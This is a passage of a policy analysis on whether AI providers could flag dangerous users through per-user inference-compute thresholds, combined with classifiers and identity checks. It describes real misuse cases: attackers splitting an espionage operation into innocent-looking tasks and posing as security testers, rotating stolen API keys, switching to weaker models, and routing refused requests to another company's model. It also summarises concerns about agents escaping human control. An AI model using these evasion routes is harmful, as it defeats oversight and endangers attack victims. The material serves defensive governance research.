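A larger campaign followed. In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba of using almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September, Anthropic was attributing to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges made between May and July, the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reported. The periods overlap, so the 151 million exchanges can't be added to the 28 million responses in eWeek's headline.

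| Company accused | Exchanges | Accounts | Total at 10,000 tokens per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | No separate figure | 1.5×10⁹ |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Hundreds | 3.4×10¹⁰ |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No separate figure | 1.3×10¹¹ |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak | 1.5×10¹² |

At its peak, the Alibaba campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 860 per account. An account that kept this up for a month would use about 2.6×10⁸ tokens, a fortieth of the monthly threshold. A threshold applied to each account would therefore have missed the campaign, the largest that Anthropic has described. If the threshold had applied to the linked accounts as a group, they would have passed it in about eight hours at the peak rate.

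The DeepSeek campaign, by contrast, would have stayed below the threshold on these assumptions even with all its accounts combined. Anthropic noticed it because the accounts sent similar traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Linking accounts can therefore expose a campaign that isn't especially large, but in such a case the warning sign is the coordination, and a compute threshold adds little.

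Anthropic used other evidence to connect accounts and identify who was behind them. It compared IP addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared the timing of requests from MiniMax with the company's published product plans. Other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. The content of the requests was also evidence. A prompt asking Claude to act as a data analyst is harmless by itself, but variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

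Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies sent much of this traffic through resellers. These proxy services run large networks of accounts on Anthropic's API and on cloud platforms, and they open a new account whenever Anthropic bans one. If a provider starts a new count for each replacement, no count will ever get large, so it has to keep one running total for the whole network, including the accounts it has banned.

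One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Counting all the compute used through such a network overstates any one customer's use, and counting only the requests that match a known pattern understates it if the same customer sent others. The provider can therefore calculate a range for a customer's use, but probably not an exact amount.

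Linking accounts can also group unrelated people. A university may put thousands of students behind one IP address, and a provider that merged accounts on that basis would wrongly count them as one heavy user. Requiring several independent signals, such as a shared payment card and matching request times, would reduce these errors but make it easier for careful groups to avoid detection.

Resold access is a problem for cybersecurity as well as for commercial copying. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in November 2026 of a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the lower cost of such attacks largely to attack software that runs on "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency didn't say how much of the activity used each, or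 how many tokens an attack took. An illegal reseller has no reason to identify its users honestly, and a know-your-customer check would at best identify the reseller or whoever lent it a name. Attacks that use open models don't appear in the provider's records.

### Use spread over several providers

A user can also split the work among providers. Someone who uses 3×10⁹ tokens at each of five providers uses 1.5×10¹⁰ in total but stays below the threshold at all five. Some bank customers similarly divide a large deposit into several small ones to avoid a report.

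Simple arithmetic suggests a remedy. If someone consumes at least θ across n providers, at least one provider must have served them at least

θ ÷ n

With five providers and a threshold θ of 10¹⁰ tokens, each provider would report everyone who used at least 2×10⁹ tokens. The regulator could then ask the other four for each reported person's usage and add up the figures. This would identify everyone above θ, provided that each person has one recognisable identity across all five providers.

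Lowering the reporting line makes the list of accounts longer. In the example, 4,555 accounts at one provider use at least 10¹⁰ tokens and 34,555 use at least 10⁹, so at a provider like this one, a line of 2×10⁹ would list somewhere between 4,555 and 34,555 accounts. Many companies serve models whose weights are public, so n could be 50 rather than five. The reporting line would then fall to 2×10⁸ tokens, and a regulator would collect the names of far more ordinary programmers.

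Some intermediaries already see use at several providers. The Databricks gateway, for instance, can apply one budget to an employee's spending on models from different companies. An intermediary that hides its end users from each provider may be the only party that can add up one person's use across those providers, though it can't count what that person buys elsewhere.

Providers exchange some information about suspected campaigns. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. In April 2026, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, committed the US government to sharing intelligence about foreign distillation campaigns with American AI companies, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. These exchanges start from a suspicion, whereas finding someone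 who merely has a large combined total across providers would require companies to compare the use of customers nobody suspects, which is much more intrusive.

### Models that users run themselves

None of these counts covers people who download an open-weight model and run it themselves. Goemans and colleagues point out that inference scaling makes this more attractive, since extra compute can narrow the gap between open models and the best closed ones. They cite DeepSeek-V3.2, a 2025 open model that scored higher than the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A malicious user who could match a closed model with so little extra compute would not need to get past the closed model's safeguards. Ruiloba Portilla's results suggest that this may not work for the hardest tasks.

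A user who rents machines for this purpose leaves a record of machine-hours with the cloud provider, but that record would look unremarkable. The earlier example of 10¹⁰ tokens on a model with 100 billion active parameters takes 2×10²¹ FLOP. One server with eight chips running at a tenth of peak speed can do this in a month, if the model fits in its memory. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, the month would cost about $17,000, compared with $100,000 at the example provider's price.

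Training is far easier to notice. A developer would need about 3,200 of the same chips, running at 40% of peak speed, to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. A know-your-customer scheme that covered only customers able to train advanced models would therefore exclude anyone renting a single eight-chip server. Lowering the limit to eight chips would bring in many university groups and small companies. The records would still show only that a customer had rented a server, which could have been training a small model, running simulations or standing idle.

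If the user owns the server, no outside party meters its use. The seller may have a record of who bought the chips, but that record can show only how much the buyer could compute, not how much they have computed or with which model.

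## Where could a per-user threshold be set?

Once a provider can count a user's compute, someone has to choose how much triggers a report. Few researchers have proposed a threshold, and the most concrete proposal would set it thousands of times higher than the compute used in the HAWK attack.

### A threshold tied to training compute

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) suggests that cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should track large amounts of inference. If the compute for a use of a model exceeded the model's training compute by a set amount, the provider would report it to a regulator, unless the user was a trusted party or had authorisation. The regulator could then investigate what the compute was for.

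Take a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP that has 100 billion active parameters. It uses 2×10¹¹ FLOP per token, so inference compute equals training compute at

10²⁵ ÷ (2×10¹¹) = 5×10¹³ tokens

At the earlier examples' price of $10 per million tokens, that costs $500 million. A heavy user who spends $100,000 a month on 10¹⁰ tokens uses 1/5,000 of this level each month and would take more than 400 years to reach it. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as inference, so a user reaches this level only by running about three times as many tokens through the model as the roughly 17 trillion it was trained on.

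In the invented distribution of a billion users, only the five largest accounts consume about 5×10¹³ tokens in a month, and they are probably intermediaries. A cloud provider that only rents out machines would see just the model provider, whose 10¹⁵ tokens a month take 2×10²⁶ FLOP, 20 times the training compute. The cloud provider would therefore report companies like Anthropic, which regulators already know about.

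A regulator could keep the threshold as a share of training compute but change the share. At 1/5,000, the threshold in this example would be 2×10²¹ FLOP, or $100,000 of use. But with any fixed share, if a developer trained a model of the same size with ten times more compute, each user could use ten times more before anyone reported it. AISI's tests suggest that the threshold should instead fall as models improve, because better models need fewer tokens for the same attack.

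Caputo acknowledges that the scheme might fail because dangerous results may not take extraordinary amounts of compute. The cheap network attacks in AISI's later tests are evidence for this concern. He also accepts that the scheme would be more intrusive than a training threshold, since the regulator would have to learn something about what the user was doing.

Another option Caputo describes is to count all compute from a model's development and deployment when deciding whether the law treats it as a frontier model. Such a count would mostly measure popularity. With the example provider's traffic, this model's use would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a day and a half, and a model with only one billion active parameters would take five months with the same traffic.

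Ord raises a more basic objection to including inference in a threshold. A model's training compute is the same for every customer, but if inference counted too, the model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. The regulator would then have to govern how people use the model, which Ord thinks is harder. As a possible fallback, he suggests covering all models above 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, plus models above a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, whose post-training lets them benefit from a lot of inference. He concedes that this adds complexity and leaves fewer clear lines.

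His objection works well against thresholds that classify models, but a per-user threshold triggers a report about an account and doesn't change the model's legal status. A regulator could still use Ord's two tiers to decide which models' use to count, so that providers wouldn't have to track someone who runs a small translation model all day. The objection does show that a per-user threshold would be harder to apply, because providers would have to check it continuously for every customer, while a developer can check a training threshold once for each model.

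### One score for training and inference

Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, argue that policymakers who leave out inference may underestimate what a model can do. They propose a score that combines both kinds of compute:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

They call the score "imperfect" and don't give values for its weights, a and b. Ord's rule of thumb suggests 1 and 0.7, with logarithms to base ten. With these weights, if training compute rises tenfold, inference compute has to fall by a factor of 10^(1/0.7), or about 27, to keep the score the same.

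Suppose a regulator sets the limit at the score of someone who uses 10¹⁰ tokens on the model from the previous example. For other models of the same size, the same score gives these limits:

| Model's training compute | User's limit in FLOP | User's limit in tokens | Cost at $10 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5.4×10²² | 2.7×10¹¹ | $2.7 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2×10²¹ | 10¹⁰ | $100,000 |
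| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.5×10¹⁹ | 3.7×10⁸ | $3,700 |

This limit gets stricter as models improve, which makes more sense than a fixed share of training compute. However, the amounts depend heavily on the score's weights. Epoch AI estimates that for most language tasks, one order of magnitude of training compute can be traded for one to two orders of magnitude of inference compute, which would put the last limit between $1,000 and $10,000. The score also keeps rising as inference compute increases, even after performance stops improving.

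A bigger difficulty is that extra inference makes a model more capable only on the task it is used for. If someone uses 10⁸ tokens on each of 100 unrelated tasks in a month and the provider puts the monthly total into the formula, the score is 1.4 higher than for any one of those tasks, as if the model had been trained with 25 times more compute. The provider could calculate a score for each task instead, but it often can't tell 100 unrelated tasks from 100 attempts at the same one.

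### Choosing the kind of threshold

The simplest choice is a fixed number of FLOP per month. It is the same at every provider, and customers can know it in advance. It accounts for model size, but not for how well a model uses its compute.

A threshold in dollars is easier to apply and corresponds more directly to what an attacker can afford. Providers already sort customers by spending. Ansari found that OpenAI's paid usage tiers start at different totals paid, from $5 to $1,000. Anthropic also limits how fast its customers can use tokens. Its lowest tier allows 30,000 input tokens a minute, or about 1.3×10⁹ in 30 days, so a customer on that tier couldn't reach 10¹⁰ in a month. The fourth tier allows up to 10 million a minute, enough to reach 10¹⁰ in 17 hours. A provider could therefore review customers when they ask for a higher limit, before heavy use begins.

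A percentile threshold flags a fixed share of users, such as the 5,000 out of a billion who use the most compute. The regulator knows the workload in advance, and the threshold rises automatically as ordinary use grows. But it flags 5,000 accounts even in a month when none of them is doing anything unusual. Customers also can't tell whether they will be above it, because that depends on how much everyone else uses. A provider with 100,000 users that applied the same share would flag nobody in most months, because that share is half a user.

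The regulator could instead flag anyone whose use rises to a set multiple of their own usual amount. The rule would also need a minimum level of use, or it would flag a person who normally asks short questions and then uploads one long document. A workable version might require both 100 times the user's earlier median and at least 10⁹ tokens. Users could still evade it by increasing their use gradually, and a company that has always used a lot could start a dangerous project without a jump in its use.

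The most direct approach is to base the threshold on tests of what a given token budget can achieve. For example, in AISI's tests on the simulated attack "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million (10⁸) tokens each. If attempts are independent, someone who uses 10⁸ tokens has a 30% chance of success, and someone who uses 10⁹ has a 97% chance. To keep the chance at or below 30% for everyone under the threshold, a regulator would have to set it at 10⁸ tokens, only twice what each programmer in the earlier examples uses in a month. A threshold of 10¹⁰ tokens would be far too high to guard against this attack, although it is about right for a project like the one on HAWK.

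This approach therefore gives a different threshold for each kind of harm, and the lowest one determines how many people the regulator has to review. The tests also have to anticipate what users will try. Goemans and colleagues doubt that a developer can foresee everything customers will get a model to do, and recommend repeating evaluations when new techniques appear. They consider forecasting especially promising for inference. For example, a tester could measure success up to 10⁸ tokens and extrapolate to 10¹⁰, which is fewer than seven doublings. If success levelled off within that range, the forecast would be too high.

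The next table applies each kind of threshold to four users. The first has jumped from 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ tokens a month. The second is a company that has used 10¹⁰ tokens a month for years. The third has made the same jump as the first, but on a model with a tenth of the active parameters and a tenth of the price. The fourth has gone from 10⁶ to 10⁸ tokens a month to attack a network.

| Threshold per month | Sudden heavy user | Established company | Heavy user of a small model | Network attacker |
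|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10²¹ FLOP | Flagged | Flagged | No | No |
| $100,000 | Flagged | Flagged | No | No |
| Top 5,000 by tokens | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | No |
| 100 times own median and at least 10⁹ tokens | Flagged | No | Flagged | No |
| 10⁸ tokens on any model that passes the network test | Flagged | Flagged | Only if the small model passes | Flagged |

Only the threshold based on tests flags the network attacker, and it would also flag many programmers. The threshold based on each user's own history best reduces the number of harmless companies on the list.

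### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Suppose a regulator sets a threshold of 2×10²¹ FLOP because a dangerous project currently needs that much. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. If inference compute fell at the same rates, the project would need only between a quarter and a thirty-sixth of the threshold after two years.

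A dollar threshold has the same problem. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues also report an estimated 90% fall in the cost of a unit of inference over 18 months. If the cost kept falling at that rate, $100,000 would buy 100 times as many tokens after three years. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has recently fallen even faster.

Meanwhile, ordinary users are consuming more. If each account's use in the example grew by 12% a month, roughly the recent rate for Google's API, it would be 15 times as high after two years. More than 34,555 accounts would then exceed 10¹⁰ tokens, compared with 4,555 today. The number of harmless users flagged by a fixed threshold would therefore keep rising, as would the number of dangerous projects it missed.

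Lowering the threshold to keep up with falling compute needs would make the list even longer. After two years, it would cover anyone who now uses more than about 18 million to 160 million tokens a month, depending on how fast compute needs fall. That might well include a programmer who uses 50 million. If these trends continue, no threshold will separate the two groups for long, and the regulator will need other information about users.

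Revising the threshold frequently would still help in the meantime. A law could specify a testing procedure whose results determine the threshold, with new tests for each major model. An annual review would be too slow, since most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models at most six months old.

### How the period changes who is flagged

A threshold of 10¹⁰ tokens corresponds to a different average rate of use over a day, a month or a year. The first three columns below keep the amount at 10¹⁰ and change the period. The last two keep roughly the same average rate as 10¹⁰ a month.

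| User | 10¹⁰ in a day | 10¹⁰ in 30 days | 10¹⁰ in a year | 3.3×10⁸ in a day | 1.2×10¹¹ in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses 10¹⁰ in 60 hours, then stops | No | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | No |
| Uses 1.5×10¹⁰ every month | No | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Uses 10⁹ every month | No | No | Flagged | No | No |

The first user works at the pace of the HAWK attack. A low daily threshold would flag this user on the first day, while there is still time to intervene, but it would also flag a library that processes its whole archive in an afternoon. An annual threshold of 10¹⁰ tokens would flag someone who splits a large project over many months. It would also flag every company that uses 10⁹ tokens a month, and most reports would arrive long after the work was done.

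If a threshold applies to calendar months, a user could consume 9×10⁹ tokens in the last two days of January and the same amount in the first two days of February. The user would have consumed 1.8×10¹⁰ tokens in four days without triggering a report. A provider can prevent this with a rolling window of the most recent 30 days. Large providers already record use minute by minute, so they could check daily, monthly and annual thresholds together without collecting new data.

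### Osogami's objections and a limit on autonomous action

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, gives four reasons why limits on inference compute are not enough. Osogami is mainly concerned with agents that escape human control, so these objections apply only partly to customers who misuse a model.

Researchers understand the effects of inference compute much less well than those of training compute. The gain from extra inference compute depends on the task, the model and the method, and many methods remain untested. AISI's later work has filled some of this gap for hacking, but because the gain differs between tasks, it is hard to choose an amount beyond which use should be illegal. A threshold that only triggers a report can be less precise, because a person still reviews the case.

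Osogami also notes that several parties can run the same agent in parallel, perhaps without knowing of each other. If the agent's search is partly random, running more copies raises the chance that one will solve the task, but also the chance that one will find a harmful shortcut. For example, if each of 100 unrelated users has a 1% chance of such an accident, the chance of at least one is 63%. No per-user threshold can prevent this, because each user can stay far below it. The problem is less serious for deliberate misuse, because people who want to pool their results have to communicate, and a provider may be able to link their accounts.

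It can also be unclear where one run of inference ends. An agent may store results and use them later, or another agent may retrieve them without knowing how much compute went into them. A monthly threshold partly avoids this problem because it counts everything a user consumes that month, however it is divided into runs. But someone can still use 10⁹ tokens a month for ten months and build on the stored results, or obtain results that took somebody else a lot of compute to produce.

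The last objection concerns agents that learn while they work. Such an agent might find a good sequence of steps through a long search, then adjust its own parameters so that it can produce the sequence at once, with very little compute, the next time. A provider could count the search and the adjustment toward the user's total, which might flag the first use, but later uses would look ordinary. This is probably the strongest of the four objections because it applies to every measure of current consumption.

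Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take before it has to consult a human. In the simplest version, regulators allow sequences of T actions once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. The count can include only actions that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software, and leave out tokens and internal reasoning. If several agents cooperate, the limit applies to their combined actions. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and their safety evidence, and a regulator would decide whether to allow deployment.

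This limit fits a runaway agent better than a compute threshold does, because harm comes from actions. It does much less against a malicious customer, because the agent would consult that same customer, who can tell it to continue. It also wouldn't restrict a long mathematical search that takes few outside actions, or a thousand separate attempts that each stay within the limit. Osogami admits that people could get around the rule through technical loopholes and has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. The proposal would work better alongside a per-user threshold than as a replacement for one.

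### How banks combine fixed amounts with suspicion

US banks have long worked with a per-user threshold. They must report a customer whose cash transactions total more than $10,000 in a day, even if the reason is innocent. They must also file a separate report when activity looks suspicious. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from the US Treasury office that collects these filings, records 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year.

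The suspicion reports start far more investigations than the cash reports. Of the criminal investigations that the IRS, the US tax authority, opened that year, 11.7% began with a filing of this kind. Among those, 89.3% began with a suspicion report and 9.2% with a cash report. Each suspicion report was about 43 times as likely as a cash report to start an investigation. These figures cover only the IRS, and other agencies may use the reports differently.

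Cash reports seem more useful once investigators have a suspect. In 66.8% of the investigations the IRS opened, at least one cash report concerned a main suspect. Records of heavy inference use might work the same way. An investigator who already suspected someone of an attack could check whether that person had used enough compute to carry it out.

Banks must also combine a customer's cash transactions from the same business day, even if they were made at different times, at different branches or through different accounts, according to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026). Among investigations with a cash report on a main suspect, 89.1% had at least one such combined report. A rule applied to each transaction separately would probably have missed many of them. The equivalent for inference is to add up a customer's use across API keys, models and accounts.

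According to the same document, a main suspect had a cash report for less than $20,000 in 46% of the investigations opened that year. Doubling the threshold to $20,000 would have removed those reports, though some of the suspects also had larger ones. No comparable figures exist for inference, because nobody has yet collected reports on inference use and compared them with later cases. A regulator could start with a low threshold for a trial period and raise it if the smallest reports turned out to be useless.

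The number of reports need not be a problem. In the example, 4,555 accounts above 10¹⁰ tokens would produce about 55,000 monthly reports a year, far fewer than the 21.5 million cash reports. Nobody has to read every cash report when it arrives, because investigators can search the database later. Storing tens of thousands of reports, mostly on harmless customers, would still raise the privacy objection.

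However, a cash threshold is easier to maintain than an inference threshold. The number of cash reports rose by only about 4% between fiscal years 2022 and 2025, with the threshold unchanged. Ansari expects inference thresholds to need regular recalibration, and the growth in token use suggests they would need it much more often than banking thresholds do.

Banking also offers a way to find use spread over several providers. Law-enforcement agencies can ask financial institutions, through FinCEN, whether they hold accounts for a particular suspect. In fiscal year 2025, they made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 people and organisations and received 64,259 positive responses, an average of more than nine per person or organisation. AI providers could answer similar requests with a suspect's token totals, and the regulator could add them up without collecting data on everyone else. This works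 only after something other than the amount of use has made someone a suspect. In banking, the suspicion often comes from a suspicion report. FinCEN notes that more than 65,000 of these reports mentioned a programme through which banks share information with each other.

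## Can heavy use be told apart from dangerous use?

A usage threshold produces a list of heavy users, and almost everyone on it is harmless. The list's usefulness depends on the base rate, the share of all customers who are dangerous.

Suppose a provider has a million business customers, five of whom are malicious. In one month, 1,000 customers pass the threshold, including four of the five. This is a very accurate test, catching 80% of the malicious customers and wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the others. But because 0.1% of a million is 1,000, only 0.4% of the flagged customers are malicious. An investigator checking them in random order would clear an average of about 200 harmless customers before reaching the first malicious one.

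### What a second signal adds

Suppose the provider also has a classifier, a program that scores the content of requests for signs of misuse. It flags 80% of malicious customers and 1% of harmless ones, regardless of how much they use. If the provider applies it to the 1,000 customers above the threshold, it flags on average 3.2 of the four malicious ones and about ten of the 996 harmless ones. About 24% of the flagged customers are malicious, but the provider misses about one more malicious customer than it would using the threshold alone.

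The same result follows from multiplying odds:

odds after both signals = base-rate odds × (d₁ ÷ f₁) × (d₂ ÷ f₂)

d is the share of malicious customers that a signal catches, and f is the share of harmless customers that it wrongly flags. The base-rate odds are 1 to 200,000, and the two d/f ratios are about 800 and 80. Multiplying the odds by both ratios gives 0.32, or roughly one malicious customer flagged for every three harmless ones.

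| Rule for raising an alarm | Malicious customers caught, of 5 | Harmless customers flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage threshold alone | 4 | 996 | 0.4% |
| Content classifier alone | 4 | 10,000 | 0.04% |
| Either signal | 4.8 | 10,986 | 0.04% |
| Both signals | 3.2 | 10 | 24% |

The calculation assumes that heavy use doesn't make a false alarm from the classifier more likely, but it probably does. If the classifier wrongly flags one request in 100,000, a harmless customer who sends 1,000 requests a month has a 1% chance of a false alarm that month, while one who sends a million can expect ten. Nearly every heavy user would then trigger both signals. A provider can reduce this problem by looking at the share of a customer's requests that the classifier flags, instead of reacting to a single flag.

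Security firms also cause false alarms because they use a lot of compute and their everyday work looks like an attack. If 50 of the 996 harmless customers are security firms and the classifier flags them all, only 5% of the alarms that meet both conditions are correct. If the provider has verified 45 of these firms and excludes their alarms, the figure rises to 18%. Knowing what a customer does can therefore matter almost as much as the classifier's accuracy.

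In a June 2026 paper, Goemans and colleagues recommend combining the same three kinds of information, which a cloud provider could monitor: who its customers are, what they send, and how much compute they use. They think compute monitoring could suit tasks such as finding vulnerabilities in code, but doubt that such use stands out.

They see different obstacles to monitoring content. If the cloud provider serves the model, software could scan the traffic and keep logs only when a highly precise filter detects a particular kind of misuse, such as pathogen development. If the customer runs their own model on rented hardware, the same scanning might require advances in confidential computing, which protects data even from the machine's owner. Even then, they question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal and commercially viable.

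They therefore prefer the combined trigger described earlier, which requires both a suspicious result from the content filter and a spike in compute, with an exception for the legitimate work of verified customers. They anticipate the objection that such schemes are premature and spread resources thin, and reply that waiting until controls on the models themselves have clearly failed would leave governments and companies unprepared. That is a good reason to study the idea, but they don't estimate how often the combined trigger's alarms would be correct.

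### What gave real misuse away?

Published cases of misuse give some idea of which signals work in practice. Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts, and the best known is *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In that campaign, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself. At the campaign's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second.

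Anthropic cites these figures as evidence that software, not people, was running the operation. They also suggest that the campaign would be easy to detect from volume or request rate, but Anthropic says only that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. This could refer to the amount of use, how long it lasted or an accumulation of suspicious content.

Request rate alone would have been weak evidence, because the traffic records from Nixon and colleagues show that plenty of ordinary software works at this pace. The total token count may not have been unusual either. A peak of 5,000 requests of 10,000 tokens each (both invented figures) would come to 5×10⁷ tokens, or 1/200 of the 10¹⁰ threshold in the earlier examples.

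The content was also hard to judge, because the attackers split the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate and told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers many more cases, from December 2025 to August 2026. The table compares several of them with the 2025 campaign and the first copying campaigns against Claude.

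| Case | What revealed it, according to Anthropic | Reported amount of use |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Its "sustained nature" | Thousands of requests at the peak |
| Research to alter the chikungunya virus | Content classifier | No figure |
| Grant application on smallpox-related viruses | Not stated; logins linked the account to a banned network | About an hour's work |
| Propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic | Tip from outside investigators | Daily articles from one account |
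| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | Batches of 50 posts |
| Dating apps with hidden AI personas | Not stated; most accounts belonged to proxy networks | 2.36 million messages in two weeks |
| Copying of Claude by three companies | Volume, structure and focus of prompts | 16 million exchanges |

The chikungunya case is the clearest success for content monitoring. In May 2026, the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military institute, would have changed how the virus spreads and evades the immune system. This one request, which no measure of compute would have picked out, led investigators to a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers covert access to AI models.

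The application on smallpox-related viruses is an even harder case for a threshold. One customer of a reseller used Claude to draft the whole document in about an hour, including the hypothesis, the experimental design and the dosing. The reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A volume alarm might have flagged the reseller, but it wouldn't have identified the customer who drafted the application. The classifier didn't block the work either, because the project aimed to weaken a virus and Anthropic considered it dual-use, meaning it could serve medicine or harm.

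The operator of the dating apps ran more than 4,700 AI personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people who thought their matches were human. The instructions to Claude resembled those of a normal companion app, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. The apps' high message count would not have revealed it either, because a popular and honest companion app would have one too.

Attackers can also hide their use within someone else's. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen API keys. The activist's software rotated between the keys so that its traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. If an owner normally used 10⁹ tokens a month and the attacker added 10⁸, the account's use would rise by only 10%.

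The copying campaigns are the best evidence for using volume as a signal. Anthropic says their hallmarks are massive volume in a few narrow areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content especially valuable for training a model. But the volume was visible only after Anthropic had linked the accounts. In a later episode, Anthropic found that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six requests per account per day.

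One case closely matches the kind of misuse that Goemans and colleagues think compute monitoring could detect. A Chinese-speaking group used Claude agents around the clock to look for flaws in security products. The agents made thousands of calls to a tool that turns finished software back into readable code, and one continuous process found more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month. Anthropic doesn't disclose what revealed the group or how many tokens it used, so the case can't show whether a threshold would have flagged it.

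These reports can't show how useful volume is as a warning sign, because they include only operations that Anthropic found and chose to publish. A company that searches mainly by content will mostly find misuse with suspicious content. A heavy user who did something dangerous with innocent-looking requests might be missing from the reports because nobody investigated heavy use.

The most systematic evidence comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. They conclude that the riskiest actors are "not always the loudest or the most prolific". The quotation refers to the number and type of hacking techniques an actor used, not to tokens. The number of techniques had a correlation of only 0.27 with the risk score,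 so it explained about 7% of the variation.

The content of the actors' requests was more informative. The 54 who used AI to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all actors. The espionage group from 2025 scored 100 with only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors used. Guru and colleagues attribute its high score to software that let Claude chain together many stages of an attack without human help. Because the score draws partly on Anthropic's own classifiers, it isn't an independent test of content monitoring, but these results suggest that the sequence of actions may be a better signal than their number.

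These cases suggest that the invented example is too favourable to thresholds. It assumed that four of the five malicious customers would exceed the threshold. If only one did, 0.1% of the threshold's alarms would be correct, and adding the classifier would raise this to about 7%. Together, the two signals would catch an average of 0.8 of the five malicious customers.

### What can follow an alarm?

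How strongly a provider should respond depends on what share of the customers it flags are malicious. If the share is 0.4%, any action against everyone flagged affects 249 harmless customers for each malicious one. If it is 24%, the action affects about three. Closing all the flagged accounts would be clearly unreasonable at 0.4% and hard to defend at 24%, but an automatic check could be reasonable at either rate.

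Such a check could compare the customer's current use with their past use, look for requests from an unfamiliar location, and see whether the account shares a payment card with banned accounts. It requires nothing from the customer and could explain many alarms within seconds.

The provider can also ask the customer why their usage jumped. A company that has just launched a product can easily explain it. Asking is particularly useful when someone has stolen a key, because the owner can say that the traffic isn't theirs. But a malicious customer can lie, as the espionage group did to Claude, and will learn from the question that the provider has noticed something.

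Human review takes much more work. If each case takes four hours, 1,000 alarms a month would occupy about 25 full-time staff, while the 13 alarms that pass both tests would take one person about a week and a half. Complicated cases take far longer. Anthropic took ten days to establish the full extent of the 2025 campaign, banning accounts as it identified them.

Some attacks are too fast for this. In one case from Anthropic's September report, criminals went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A provider can stop this kind of attack only with automatic limits. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic's most capable models already have safeguards that block individual requests for things like ransomware or mass data theft. A comparable limit on heavy use would slow an account down, or hold it at its current level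 until someone had reviewed it.

Another kind of limit restricts users to weaker models. A researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher did all of it on two of the weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that the researcher got little more than help with clerical tasks and study design.

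When Anthropic sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require the user to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. Bans often work only briefly. The operator of the chikungunya platform was back within days, and when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to another. Anthropic therefore tries to trace proxy accounts to the organisation behind them before banning them, which is more effective but lets the activity continue for longer.

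Blocked users can also turn to another company's model. The chikungunya platform's developer added a feature that passed sensitive requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. In such cases, a report to other companies may be more useful than the block. After the 2025 campaign, Anthropic notified affected organisations, authorities and industry partners. A report based on heavy use alone would be hard to justify, since the customer reported would nearly always be innocent.

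### Wider access for verified users

Providers can avoid many false alarms by finding out in advance who has a good reason to do suspicious-looking work. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and later added tiers for people who do more to prove that they defend computer systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI states the principle in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

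The programme is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI tells individual applicants to check their subscription plan, account security settings, hardware security keys and identity verification. Companies can request access for a whole team. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI says that members also have to describe their professional use, and concedes that these measures won't prevent all misuse.

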